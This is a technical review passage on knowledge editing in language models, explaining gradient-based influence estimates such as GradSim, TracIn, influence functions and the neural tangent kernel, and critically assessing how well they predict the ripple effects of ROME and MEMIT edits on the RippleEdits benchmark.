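# Gradient similarity as a measure of entanglement between facts in neural networks, and why it correlates poorly with side effects

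## Facts, edits and side effects in a language model

Knowledge editing techniques change a chosen fact in a language model by altering the model's weights directly, without retraining it. Engineers can use them to correct an outdated or mistaken answer with little compute. But because facts share weights, an edit to one fact often changes others.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The edited model should now also answer that DiCaprio speaks Arabic and that the currency of his country of citizenship is the Syrian pound. Most other answers should stay the same, including his mother's name and the population of Poland. According to Qin and colleagues, the edited fact itself changes as intended more than 90 percent of the time,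 but related facts that should change with it often don't, and unrelated facts sometimes do. They proposed a score called GradSim, meant to predict which facts will change together by comparing their gradients in the unedited model.

### Facts, probabilities and gradients

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In editing research, a fact is a prompt together with its answer, such as "The capital of Denmark is" and "Copenhagen". Researchers often write this fact as the subject, relation and object triple (Denmark, capital, Copenhagen), which is convenient because public databases store facts that way. But the model receives only a prompt, and one triple can be worded as many different prompts.

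The natural measure of how firmly a model holds a fact is the probability it gives to the answer after the prompt. When the answer has several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a prompt *q* and an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

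A log-probability is never above zero. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to about −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 to about −4.6. If an edit lowers a fact's log-probability by 1, the answer becomes about 2.7 times less likely.

All these probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most editing experiments use models with between 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL) and 8 billion (the smaller Llama 3), which is small by present standards. The gradient of a fact's log-probability is a vector with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter changes. If the entry for some parameter is 3, raising that parameter by 0.001 and leaving the rest alone raises the log-probability by about 0.003. This approximation holds only for small changes, because the gradient itself changes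 as the parameters change.

The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes all the gradient's billions of entries in one forward and one backward pass, instead of nudging parameters one at a time. The model first runs forward from prompt to answer, storing its intermediate results. The algorithm then works backward from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each layer's output. This vector is the error signal. Combining it with the stored results gives the gradient entries for every parameter in the layer.

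### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each token in the text, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer adds two things to what is already there:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state after layer *l*, *a* is the output of attention, and *m* is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so researchers describe a residual stream running through the network. The term goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

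The MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them. If *x* is the hidden state after a rescaling step, then

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad v = W_{\text{out}}\,k$$

The vector *k* is the key, and the vector *v*, which is added to the residual stream, is the value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. The key is longer than the value, typically four times the length of the hidden state (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). On this view, the output matrix works like a lookup table. Given the key for "Space Needle", it returns a value that carries information about the Space Needle.

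The idea has two versions. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each neuron responds to some pattern in the text and contributes its own vector to the output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the activations of all the neurons together as a single key and the matrix as a linear memory that maps keys to values. Editing methods rely on the second version.

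Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, then restored hidden states one at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

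Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes the output matrix of one middle-layer MLP. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, it proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the subject's name through the model after a number of short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token.
2. It searches for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token, with a penalty for disturbing what the model otherwise predicts about the subject.
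3. It changes the matrix so that the key now returns the new value, while altering the matrix's response to other keys as little as possible.

A later method, MEMIT, extends this to many facts at once. The success of these edits is good evidence that a fact can be written into a middle-layer MLP, but weaker evidence that training had stored the old fact only there. For side effects, it matters more that the layer applies the same matrix to every prompt, so a change made for the Space Needle can affect facts about any other subject.

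### Propagation, side effects and entanglement

Researchers call the changes that spread from an edit "ripple effects", but they use the term differently. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, mean the changes that an edit logically requires, which a good editing method should produce. For example, a footballer who has changed teams may have a new country of residence. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, mean damage that an editing method should eliminate completely. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, in *RippleBench*, also apply the term to unintended effects.

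This report uses "ripple effect" for any change that an edit causes in a fact other than the edited one. Propagation is a wanted ripple effect, in which a fact that follows from the edited one changes with it. A side effect is an unwanted ripple effect, in which a fact that should stay the same changes.

Both rates are poor even for recent editors. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editing methods to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and examined facts close to each edit. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7 percent went from a right answer to a wrong one. The method with the highest propagation rate, GLAME, also had the fewest side effects, though it still broke 54.5 percent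 of the facts it should have preserved.

Some side effects of an edit affect other facts about the same subject, as when a change to DiCaprio's citizenship also disturbs the model's answer about his mother. Others affect facts with no visible connection to the edit. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit to a political fact that alters the model's answer about music. Wang and colleagues argue that the split is superficial, because both kinds arise when the model represents two facts in similar ways, and facts about one subject are a common case of that. They may well be right about the cause, but the split still matters for measurement. A researcher can list the other facts about DiCaprio from a database, but no database lists which facts about music an edit in politics will break. Researchers have to measure these distant side effects by comparing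 the model's answers before and after the edit on control facts, which nobody edited.

Two such facts are usually called entangled, which loosely means that they tend to change together, but the literature defines the term only through the scores used to measure it. Baser and colleagues describe entanglement as overlap in how the model encodes two facts, and measure it by comparing hidden states at one layer. Huang and colleagues describe it as a tendency to change together that the model acquired in pre-training, and measure it by comparing gradients, which they call an operational proxy. Two facts can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other without either score being wrong. The tendency may also depend on the editing method, since each method changes the weights differently. Researchers can still test whether a score computed before an edit predicts the changes that follow.

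### The RippleEdits benchmark

Much of the evidence on such predictions comes from RippleEdits, a benchmark Cohen and colleagues built from Wikidata, a public database of triples. It has 2,000 edits based on recently added facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects. These add up to 4,000, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, all about facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object in the database.

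The questions fall into six tests. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What should hold after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | Yes |
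| Subject aliasing | The edit also holds under Prince's full name | Yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | No |

The first four tests measure propagation and the last two measure side effects. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had produced the relevant facts before the edit, so that gaps in the model's prior knowledge would not affect the results.

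Averaged over the tests, the weight-editing methods scored only 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model. They did much better on subject aliasing, with at least 86.8 percent in every setting, but poorly on relation specificity. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three sets of edits, ROME preserved only 37.6 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same, and MEMIT 39.1 percent. Huang and colleagues found similar rates three years later on a larger model.

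An edit can strongly affect a related fact and still fail a propagation test. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 XL and found that the model still gave the old answer in 27 percent of them. In 42 percent it produced a wrong object or unrelated text, and in 31 percent it gave a non-answer such as "unknown". This makes test results harder to predict from how closely two facts are linked.

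RippleEdits has a larger gap in its tests for side effects, because both of its "no change" tests concern only the edited subject. Preservation supplies only about one question for every two edits, so most of the "no change" questions test relation specificity. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not check distant facts. If an edit to the capital of France changed the model's answer about the population of Poland, the benchmark would not detect it. They add that such a test is hard to build because it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

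### Correlation coefficients

Researchers judge a score like GradSim by its correlation with the changes they observe. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for ranks, so only the order of the values matters. Both run from −1 to 1. If a score ranks control facts by expected damage and the data are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.05 means that, of two facts picked at random, the one with the higher score is the more damaged about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. This rises to about 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 86% at 0.9.

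## How the inner product of two gradients estimates influence

GradSim is one of several scores based on the same estimate of how much a small training step on one example changes a model's output on another. Researchers had derived this estimate several times for other purposes before anyone applied it to knowledge editing.

### From a training step to an inner product

Take two facts, *x* and *y*. Let $g_x$ and $g_y$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities at the model's current parameters, θ. A plain gradient step that raises log P(*x*) moves each parameter in proportion to its entry in $g_x$:

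$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, g_x$$

The step size η, also called the learning rate, is a small positive number. Most papers describe the same step as lowering a loss, usually −log P(*x*). Using the loss instead flips the sign of both gradients, so their inner product stays the same.

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates what this step does to *y*. It treats log P(*y*) as a straight-line function of the parameters near θ. For any small parameter change Δθ, it multiplies each parameter's change by the matching entry of $g_y$ and adds up the results:

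$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx g_y \cdot \Delta\theta$$

For the gradient step on *x*, Δθ is $\eta g_x$, so

$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx \eta\, (g_x \cdot g_y)$$

The predicted change in log P(*y*) is the gradient inner product times the step size η. Training on *x* makes the answer to *y* more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. The estimate is symmetric, since a step on *y* with the same η would change log P(*x*) by the same amount.

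The largest part of what the expansion leaves out is usually the second-order term:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_x^{\top} H_y\, g_x$$

Here $H_y$ is the Hessian of log P(*y*), the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how quickly $g_y$ changes as the parameters move. Doubling the step size doubles the estimate but quadruples this error. The error is also large when $g_x$ is long, or when log P(*y*) curves sharply in the direction of the step. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the estimate is close to zero, so even a modest second-order term can make up most of the real change.

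### Inner product and cosine similarity

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with $g_x$ = (3, 4) and η = 0.01. The table shows the estimate for three possible second facts.

| Gradient of *y* | Inner product with (3, 4) | Predicted change in log P(*y*) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.024 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

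In the first row the answer becomes about 27 percent more likely, and in the second about 2 percent. The cosine is the same in both because it depends only on direction. The inner product also contains the two lengths:

$$g_x \cdot g_y = \|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|\cos(g_x, g_y)$$

For a single edit, $\|g_x\|$ is the same for every control fact. Ranking control facts by cosine therefore differs from ranking them by predicted change only in that it leaves out $\|g_y\|$. This length is the control fact's sensitivity, meaning how fast log P(*y*) changes when the parameters move in the direction that affects it most.

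Sensitivity depends partly on how confident the model already is. A language model gives each token a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − P, where P is the answer's probability, so it falls from 0.5 at P = 0.5 to 0.01 at P = 0.99. Facts to which the model assigns high probability therefore tend to have small gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call the resulting bias in influence estimates a "low-loss penalty".

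Cosine similarity also hides an asymmetry. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, wanted to know which inputs a network treats as alike. They had trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using badly aligned maps as labels, and it produced much better alignments than the labels themselves. Their explanation was that errors average out over similar examples, which required a definition of "similar". They chose to ask how much *y*'s output changes when a parameter update changes *x*'s output by one unit:

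$$k(x, y) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{\|g_x\|^2}$$

This ratio arguably suits edits better than a fixed step size, because an editor normally keeps going until the new answer becomes the most probable. In the table's second row, to first order, raising log P(*x*) by one unit raises log P(*y*) by only 0.096, while raising log P(*y*) by one unit raises log P(*x*) by 9.6. The cosine of 0.96 is the geometric mean of these two numbers and does not show that they differ by a factor of 100.

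Research on tracing a model's predictions back to its training data still gives a good reason to normalise. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so mislabelled or unusual examples with huge gradients appear influential for almost every prediction. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this problem on an image classifier using influence functions, a relative of the inner product. They listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 different images, to which the model gave a mean probability of 0.511. Dividing each score by the size of the parameter change that the training image causes raised the number of different images to about 26,430 and their mean probability to 0.928.

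In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used gradients to select training data for chatbots. They averaged the gradient over the tokens of each response and found that short responses had larger gradients. The inner product therefore heavily favoured short examples, and the models trained on them did markedly worse, so Xia and colleagues switched to cosine similarity.

These arguments mostly concern the length of $g_x$, because a researcher who traces a prediction fixes *y* and compares many candidates for *x*. Someone predicting side effects fixes the edit *x* and compares many control facts *y*, so dividing by $\|g_y\|$ removes a real difference between the facts being ranked. With the raw product, however, facts that the model barely knew would tend to have long gradients and could rank at the top for every edit. For a related measure of gradient alignment, *Extreme Memorization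 via Scale of Initialization* (2020) divides by the mean gradient length, a compromise that sets a common scale but preserves the differences between examples.

One practical advantage of the cosine is that it is the same whether one differentiates P(*y*) or log P(*y*). The gradient of P(*y*) is the gradient of log P(*y*) multiplied by P(*y*), which is positive, so both gradients point in the same direction.

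### Predicting help and harm during training

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) uses the inner product to study how networks generalise. It calls two examples "stiff" if a small step on one also lowers the loss on the other, measured by the sign of the inner product or the cosine between the two gradients. Early in an image classifier's training, a step on one image helped only other images of the same class. Later, it helped other classes too. Once the network began to overfit, both effects faded towards zero, because each further improvement depended on details of a single image. Two examples can thus be closely linked at one stage of training and nearly independent at another.

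The sign of the product can also be used to predict whether a training step will damage earlier learning. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses it to keep networks trained on a sequence of tasks from forgetting the earlier ones. The method stores some examples from every past task. Before each step, it computes the inner product between the new task's gradient and the gradient of each past task. If any product is negative, the step would probably raise the loss on that task, so the method replaces the step with the closest one for which no product is negative.

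They tested this on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over each task, an ordinary network lost an average of 40 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, and the protected network lost 2. This is good evidence that the sign of the product helps predict harm. But unlike a score computed once for two single facts, the method benefits from recomputing the gradients at every step and averaging each past-task gradient over many examples.

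Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended the estimate from one step to a whole training run. Their method, TracIn, starts from an ideal definition. Whenever training uses an example *z*, record how much the loss ℓ on a test example *z*′ falls, and add up these amounts. If each step uses a single example, the totals for all training examples sum exactly to the fall in the test loss over the run. Replacing each recorded fall with its first-order estimate gives

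$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are the parameters and step size at step *t*, and $z_t$ is the example used there. When a step uses a batch of examples, each one gets its own product divided by the batch size.

Computing this sum would mean replaying the training run. Pruthi and colleagues instead use *k* checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers routinely save during training:

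$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z')$$

The approximation assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant step size. It no longer depends on which batch *z* was in, so it also applies to examples outside the training set, for which it estimates the effect a step on *z* would have had at each checkpoint. Scoring two facts relies on this interpretation, which doesn't require knowing whether the exact prompt was in the training data. With a single checkpoint and gradients scaled to length one, the formula becomes the cosine similarity between the two facts' gradients, up to a constant factor.

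Pruthi and colleagues also tested the first-order approximation. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images at individual training steps and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The approximation can therefore be very accurate for ordinary training steps, though this network was small and each change was small.

### The neural tangent kernel

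The same derivation works for a network's outputs as well as for its loss. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this version to understand how training changes the function that a network computes. For a network with one output *f*, the neural tangent kernel of two inputs is

$$\Theta(x, y) = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

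This is again a gradient inner product. ("Kernel" is the general name for a function that measures the similarity of two inputs in this way.) A language model has one output score per token in its vocabulary, so the kernel of two prompts is a matrix with an entry for every pair of scores. For facts with single-token answers, the chain rule connects it to the earlier product:

$$g_x \cdot g_y = r_x^{\top}\, \Theta(x, y)\, r_y$$

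Here $r_x$ is the gradient of log P(*x*) with respect to the output scores. It is positive for the answer's token and negative for the other tokens. The kernel describes how the scores for the two prompts change together, and the *r* vectors weight those changes by how much they affect the log probabilities of the two answers.

In a real network the kernel changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the parameters. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in a fully connected network that starts from random weights with a specific scaling, in the limit where the layer widths tend to infinity. In this limit each parameter barely moves, but the many small movements together still change the output. The straight-line approximation then holds throughout training, so output gradients measured at the start would still be valid at the end. Even then, $r_x$ and $r_y$ would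 change as the answers became more or less likely.

The theorem doesn't cover the models that engineers edit, because these are transformers of finite width and an edit starts from trained weights instead of random ones. A constant kernel is best seen as the ideal case, in which a score computed in advance would stay current longest.

### Influence functions and Adam

Influence functions answer a different counterfactual question from TracIn. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight and then ran until the total loss reached its new minimum. For a small extra weight ε on *x*, the answer is

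$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx \epsilon\, g_y^{\top} H^{-1} g_x$$

where *H* is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the other training examples resist it there. Movement in flat directions meets little resistance and can go further.

Including the inverse Hessian can change the result substantially. In the two-parameter example, suppose the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 4 along the second. Then $H^{-1}g_x$ is (3, 1), and its inner product with (−4, 3) is −9, whereas the plain inner product was zero. Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula counted every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, though many were harmful.

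The formula assumes that the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and that training has reached its minimum. Neither is true of large neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the original version performs poorly in practice. A newer version replaces *H* with *G* + λ*I*. Here *G* is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature that is never negative in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive damping constant. With this change, the formula instead estimates how the model would respond to extra weight on *x* if its other predictions and its parameters had to stay close to their current values.

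A knowledge editor tries to do something similar. When λ is very large, the damping outweighs the curvature, and the formula reduces to $g_x \cdot g_y$ times a constant. The plain inner product therefore penalises movement equally in all directions, whether or not it would disturb the model's other predictions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) makes a similar point about normalised scores, describing gradient cosine as the "no-curvature" limit of Barshan and colleagues' method.

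The optimizer matters as well. Engineers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which doesn't move the parameters along the raw gradient. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Xia and colleagues therefore replace the training example's gradient with this rescaled update, Γ:

$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx \eta\, (g_y \cdot \Gamma_x)$$

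On Adam's first step, the rescaling reduces each entry to roughly its sign, so $g_x$ = (3, 4) becomes approximately (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with (−4, 3) is −1, so the predicted change in log P(*y*) is −0.01 instead of zero. On later steps, Γ also depends on earlier examples, so the score for two facts varies with the training history. Xia and colleagues get the running averages from a short preliminary training run on a random sample of the data. Their final score, which *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) also uses, sums the cosine between $g_y$ and $\Gamma_x$ over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.

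### When the estimate is accurate

The inner product is a good estimate of influence when the step is small, follows the gradient, changes the same parameters the gradients cover, and starts from the point in training where the gradients were computed.

How small a step must be for the estimate to be accurate depends on the curvature. In the first row of the table, if log P(*y*) has a curvature of −20 along the step, the estimate at η = 0.01 is 0.24, and the second-order term lowers it to 0.215. At η = 0.1 the estimate is 2.4 and the second-order term is −2.5, so the predicted large rise becomes a slight fall. The estimate can also exceed the largest possible rise. An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of about −0.11, which cannot rise by 0.24. Edits often need large changes, such as raising a new answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, which raises its log-probability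 by 4.5.

Adam and momentum both turn the step away from the direction of the current gradient, and editors such as ROME compute their weight changes differently. The more general estimate, $g_y \cdot \Delta\theta$, still works for any small change to the weights, but it requires knowing Δθ. The edit must therefore be largely worked out first, so the estimate loses much of the advantage of a score computed beforehand.

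Even for a tiny step, the inner product can mislead if it includes parameters that the update doesn't change. Suppose an update changes only the second of the two parameters. For $g_x$ = (3, 4) and $g_y$ = (−4, 3), the predicted change at η = 0.01 is 0.01 × 4 × 3 = 0.12. The full inner product is zero only because it includes the first parameter's term, −12, which cancels the second's term, 12, even though the first parameter never moves. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when an edit changes one matrix in one layer, since a full gradient has entries for every matrix in the model.

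Finally, gradients change as the weights change. Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn sum better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. An edit to a finished model starts from the last checkpoint, so that is still the right one to use, but only for the first small step. After many steps, or after an earlier edit to the same model, both gradients may have changed, and an accurate estimate would require recomputing them.

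## GradSim and the experiments that introduced it

GradSim carries the gradient comparison over from training steps to knowledge edits. Qin and colleagues compute each fact's gradient once, in the unedited model, and take the cosine between the two:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the fact to be edited, *y* is another fact, and *q* and *a* are their prompts and answers. Using log-probabilities instead of probabilities would give the same score, as with any gradient cosine.

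Qin and colleagues treat a fact's gradient as a map of where the model stores that fact, since the largest entries belong to the parameters that most affect the answer. They hypothesize that facts stored in similar parameters respond similarly to an edit, whether or not they are logically related.

The geometry supports this when the cosine is close to 1. If the two gradients point the same way, any small change to the weights moves both facts in the same direction. To see what happens at lower scores, scale both gradients to length one and call them *u* (for *x*) and *v* (for *y*). If their cosine is *c*, then

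$$v = c\,u + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;w$$

where *w* is a unit vector perpendicular to *u*. The change in *x* depends only on how far the edit moves along *u*, and reveals nothing about movement along *w*. At a cosine of 0.95, *v* is 0.95 parts *u* and 0.31 parts *w*. At 0.5 it is 0.5 parts *u* and 0.87 parts *w*, so most of the change in *y* may come from a part of the edit that doesn't affect *x* at all.

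The evidence that gradients show where a model stores a fact is weak. Qin and colleagues took three wordings of one fact, that the currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship is the Syrian pound, and added up the absolute values of the gradient entries in each layer's MLP output matrix. In each layer, the three wordings had very similar totals. But two gradients can have identical totals even if they are perpendicular. The comparison also included no unrelated fact, whose totals might have been just as similar.

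### Old answers and new ones

The formula uses the gradients of the original answers, such as "United States" for DiCaprio's citizenship and "English" for his language. However, the edit raises the probability of a new answer, "Syria", and a propagation test checks whether "Arabic" becomes more likely too. Elsewhere, Qin and colleagues use the gradients of the new answers, so it is unclear which version produced the main results. In an example on their conference poster, an edit makes the actor Jet Li a citizen of Singapore. The edited model correctly gives his new currency, the Singapore dollar, which has a high GradSim with the edit, but it still answers "Chinese" for his language instead of "English", which has a low GradSim.

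The choice matters most for control facts. For the same prompt, raising the new answer's probability usually lowers the old answer's, so the two answers' gradients tend to point in opposing directions. When both facts are supposed to change, swapping old answers for new reverses both gradients, and the sign of the cosine stays the same. A control fact keeps its answer, so the swap reverses only the edited fact's gradient, and the sign flips. For example, if the control fact is the name of DiCaprio's mother, a positive score computed with "United States" suggests that the edit will make her name less likely, while a positive score computed with "Syria" suggests that it will make her name more likely. The facts most at risk could therefore have either the highest or the lowest scores, depending on the version.

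### Correlation with propagation

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits, mainly on its edits to popular subjects, because models are more likely to know the relevant facts. They applied ROME and MEMIT to LLaMA2-7B, and ROME to GPT-2 XL. In a fourth setting, they again applied ROME to LLaMA2-7B, using the benchmark's recently added facts. The main analysis covers only the four propagation tests.

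They measured propagation in three ways. The exact match rate is the share of 50 sampled answers, each at most 15 tokens long, that contain the correct new answer. The absolute gain, *G*, is the change in that answer's log-probability, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities after and before the edit. With θ′ for the edited parameters and a prime on an answer to mark the new one:

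$$G(y) = \log \frac{P_{\theta'}(a'_y \mid q_y)}{P_{\theta}(a'_y \mid q_y)}$$

The relative gain, $G(y)/G(x)$, divides this by the gain of the edited fact itself, to allow for some edits being harder than others.

The table gives the correlation of GradSim with each measure, Pearson's coefficient first and Spearman's second.

| Setting | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
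| LLaMA2-7B, ROME, popular | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT, popular | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, popular | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME, recent | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.50 |

Qin and colleagues highlight a Pearson correlation "as high as 0.85", which is the highest of the twelve. For relative gain, the other three settings have Pearson correlations of about 0.1 or less, though their Spearman correlations are between 0.46 and 0.64. The likely reason is that relative gain is a ratio. If an edit raises the log-probability of its own new answer by only 0.1 and that of a related answer by 2, the relative gain is 20, while the plots span only a few units around zero. A few such points can distort Pearson's coefficient but barely affect the ranks. Spearman's coefficient is therefore the better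 measure here, and it suggests a moderate to strong relationship in every setting.

The slopes of the fitted lines vary much more between settings than the correlations do. For ROME on LLaMA2-7B with popular subjects, an increase of 0.1 in GradSim goes with an increase of 2.8 in the new answer's log-probability, which makes the answer about 16 times more likely. For recent facts with the same model and editor, the increase is 1.0, a factor of 2.7. On GPT-2 XL the factor is 1.4. So even if GradSim ranks facts well within one setting, a score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to the same amount of change in every setting.

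### Two clusters of points

The points in the scatter plots form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. This makes the correlations harder to interpret, because two clusters can produce a high coefficient even when the variables are unrelated within each cluster.

Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, simulated two groups of 100 points. One group averaged about 40 on both variables and the other about 43. The correlations within the groups were 0.01 and 0.08, but the correlation over all 200 points was 0.76. For two large groups of equal size, the pooled covariance is

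$$C = \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2} + \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2)(\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2)}{4}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariances within the groups and the bars denote group means. The second term is positive whenever one group is higher on both variables. The distortion can also run the other way. In another of Saccenti's simulations, a correlation of 0.72 within each group fell to 0.20 when the groups were pooled. Spearman's coefficient offers only partial protection, because a whole cluster of high points takes up all the top ranks.

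One plausible source of clusters in the GradSim data is subject aliasing. These questions repeat the edited fact with another name for the subject, so their gradients should be close to the edit's, and editors handle them very well. Aliases make up about 27 percent of the propagation questions on popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B answered all of them correctly after ROME edits, but averaged about 28 percent on the other propagation tests, weighted by the number of questions. At these rates, a score that only marked whether a question was an alias would correlate with success at about 0.64. This figure is rough because Cohen and colleagues used an earlier version of the model and excluded questions it could not answer before the edit. But it suggests that a large part of GradSim's correlation could come from recognising reworded versions of the edit.

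Qin and colleagues have a partial reply, since they labelled the points by test and describe the relationship as consistent across all four. But they don't report a coefficient for each test or cluster, so it is hard to tell how well GradSim ranks facts within them. A score that only separates the two clusters could still be useful for guessing which facts will change with an edit, but it wouldn't help predict which of two non-aliases is more likely to change.

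They also acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not a cause, and offer no way to use GradSim to improve an edit. In the aliasing example, for instance, two prompts that share most of their words may have similar gradients and also respond alike to an edit, without either similarity causing the other.

### Negation, over-ripple and cross-lingual transfer

Qin and colleagues also examined three kinds of failure. The statement in the paper's abstract that these failures "are often associated with very low GradSim" describes only one of them well.

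The first is negation. After an edit makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The log-probability of the new answer rises almost as much after the negated prompt as after the original one. In the fitted line, each additional unit of gain for the original prompt goes with 0.8 units for the negated one. According to the paper's main text, GradSim between the two prompts is very high, which contradicts the abstract but fits the hypothesis, since the two prompts' answers change together even though they shouldn't. A high GradSim can therefore predict that an answer will change without indicating whether the change is correct.

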